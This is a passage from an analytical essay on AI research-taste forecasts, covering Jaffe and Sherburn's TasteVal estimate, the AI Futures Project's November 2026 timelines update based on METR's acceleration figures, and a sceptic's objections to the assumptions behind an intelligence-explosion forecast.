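Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. The 95% interval for their estimate is 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, so their data do not rule out Kokotajlo's original assumption of 8. Going from 8 points per doubling to 4.6 would mean that taste improves about 74% faster. The AI Futures Project had responded more cautiously to preliminary results from *TasteVal*. Eli Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves by about 10%, from 2.1 to 2.3, and Kokotajlo left his at 3.

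### The November 2026 update

Three months later, the group expected an explosion much sooner, mainly for a different reason. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Under Kokotajlo's August parameters, which Jaffe and Sherburn also used, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4%. If METR is right, the 51% and 2030.5 in the table therefore come from a version of the model that had already underestimated the acceleration.

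Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration. In those simulations, AI typically matched the best human researcher by February 2027. Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line gave a date of July or September 2027. All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, their median dates for the easier milestone of fully automated coding ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

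Like *TasteVal*, the update suggests that progress is likely to be faster than Kokotajlo's August parameters implied. It is weaker evidence for an explosion driven by taste alone, because automated coding may have caused much of the acceleration. The estimate also covers only Anthropic, and METR would not be surprised if the company's true speed were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

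The simulations that matched METR's estimate also suggest that *TasteVal* may overstate the models' taste. In the typical simulation, AI had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026, but the best model in *TasteVal* was more than twice as efficient as the best experts. Small problems that can be scored quickly may be easier for AI than the work of a leading laboratory.

### Assumptions a sceptic would reject

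The substitution assumes that taste will keep improving as fast as it has since December 2025. Before then, the multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points, about half as fast as Kokotajlo assumed. If improvement slowed to that rate again, an explosion driven by taste would be less likely than his 51%. Models' final scores have not accelerated, which gives some reason to expect slower progress.

Experience may also go out of date. *Research is exploration* describes taste as a stock that loses value as a field advances, because rules learned from old experiments fit new ones less well. In the AI Futures Model, taste depends only on effective compute, so it never loses value this way. If taste does lose value quickly, automated researchers will continually need new experiments to maintain it, and the supply of processors will limit progress again.

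Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that the parts of taste they did not measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as quickly. The evidence so far is discouraging. In Baig and colleagues' test, models were worse than researchers at judging proposals, and in Zhong and colleagues' test they were worse at writing them. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published but mostly fail to pick better questions.

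These measure how good models are, not how fast they are improving, but a difference in speed between choosing problems and choosing experiments would matter a great deal. Suppose the two skills count equally, so that overall taste is their geometric mean. If only the choice of experiments improves, doubling every 4.6 points, overall taste doubles every 9.2 points, which is slower than Kokotajlo assumed before the substitution.

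The calculation also applies a rate from one processor to laboratories that run thousands of processors in parallel on much larger models. A sceptic can object that the largest runs give much slower and more expensive feedback. The error could also go the other way, since Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that AI companies are not yet training their models specifically for experimental taste.

Human researchers may also remain part of the process. Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in which progress sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 0.154 in logarithmic terms, or about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated an increase of only 0.09, without allowing for better taste. With that allowance, progress sustains itself for most plausible values of the model's other parameters, provided that AI directs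 every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself for only about half of those values, and for none of them once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.
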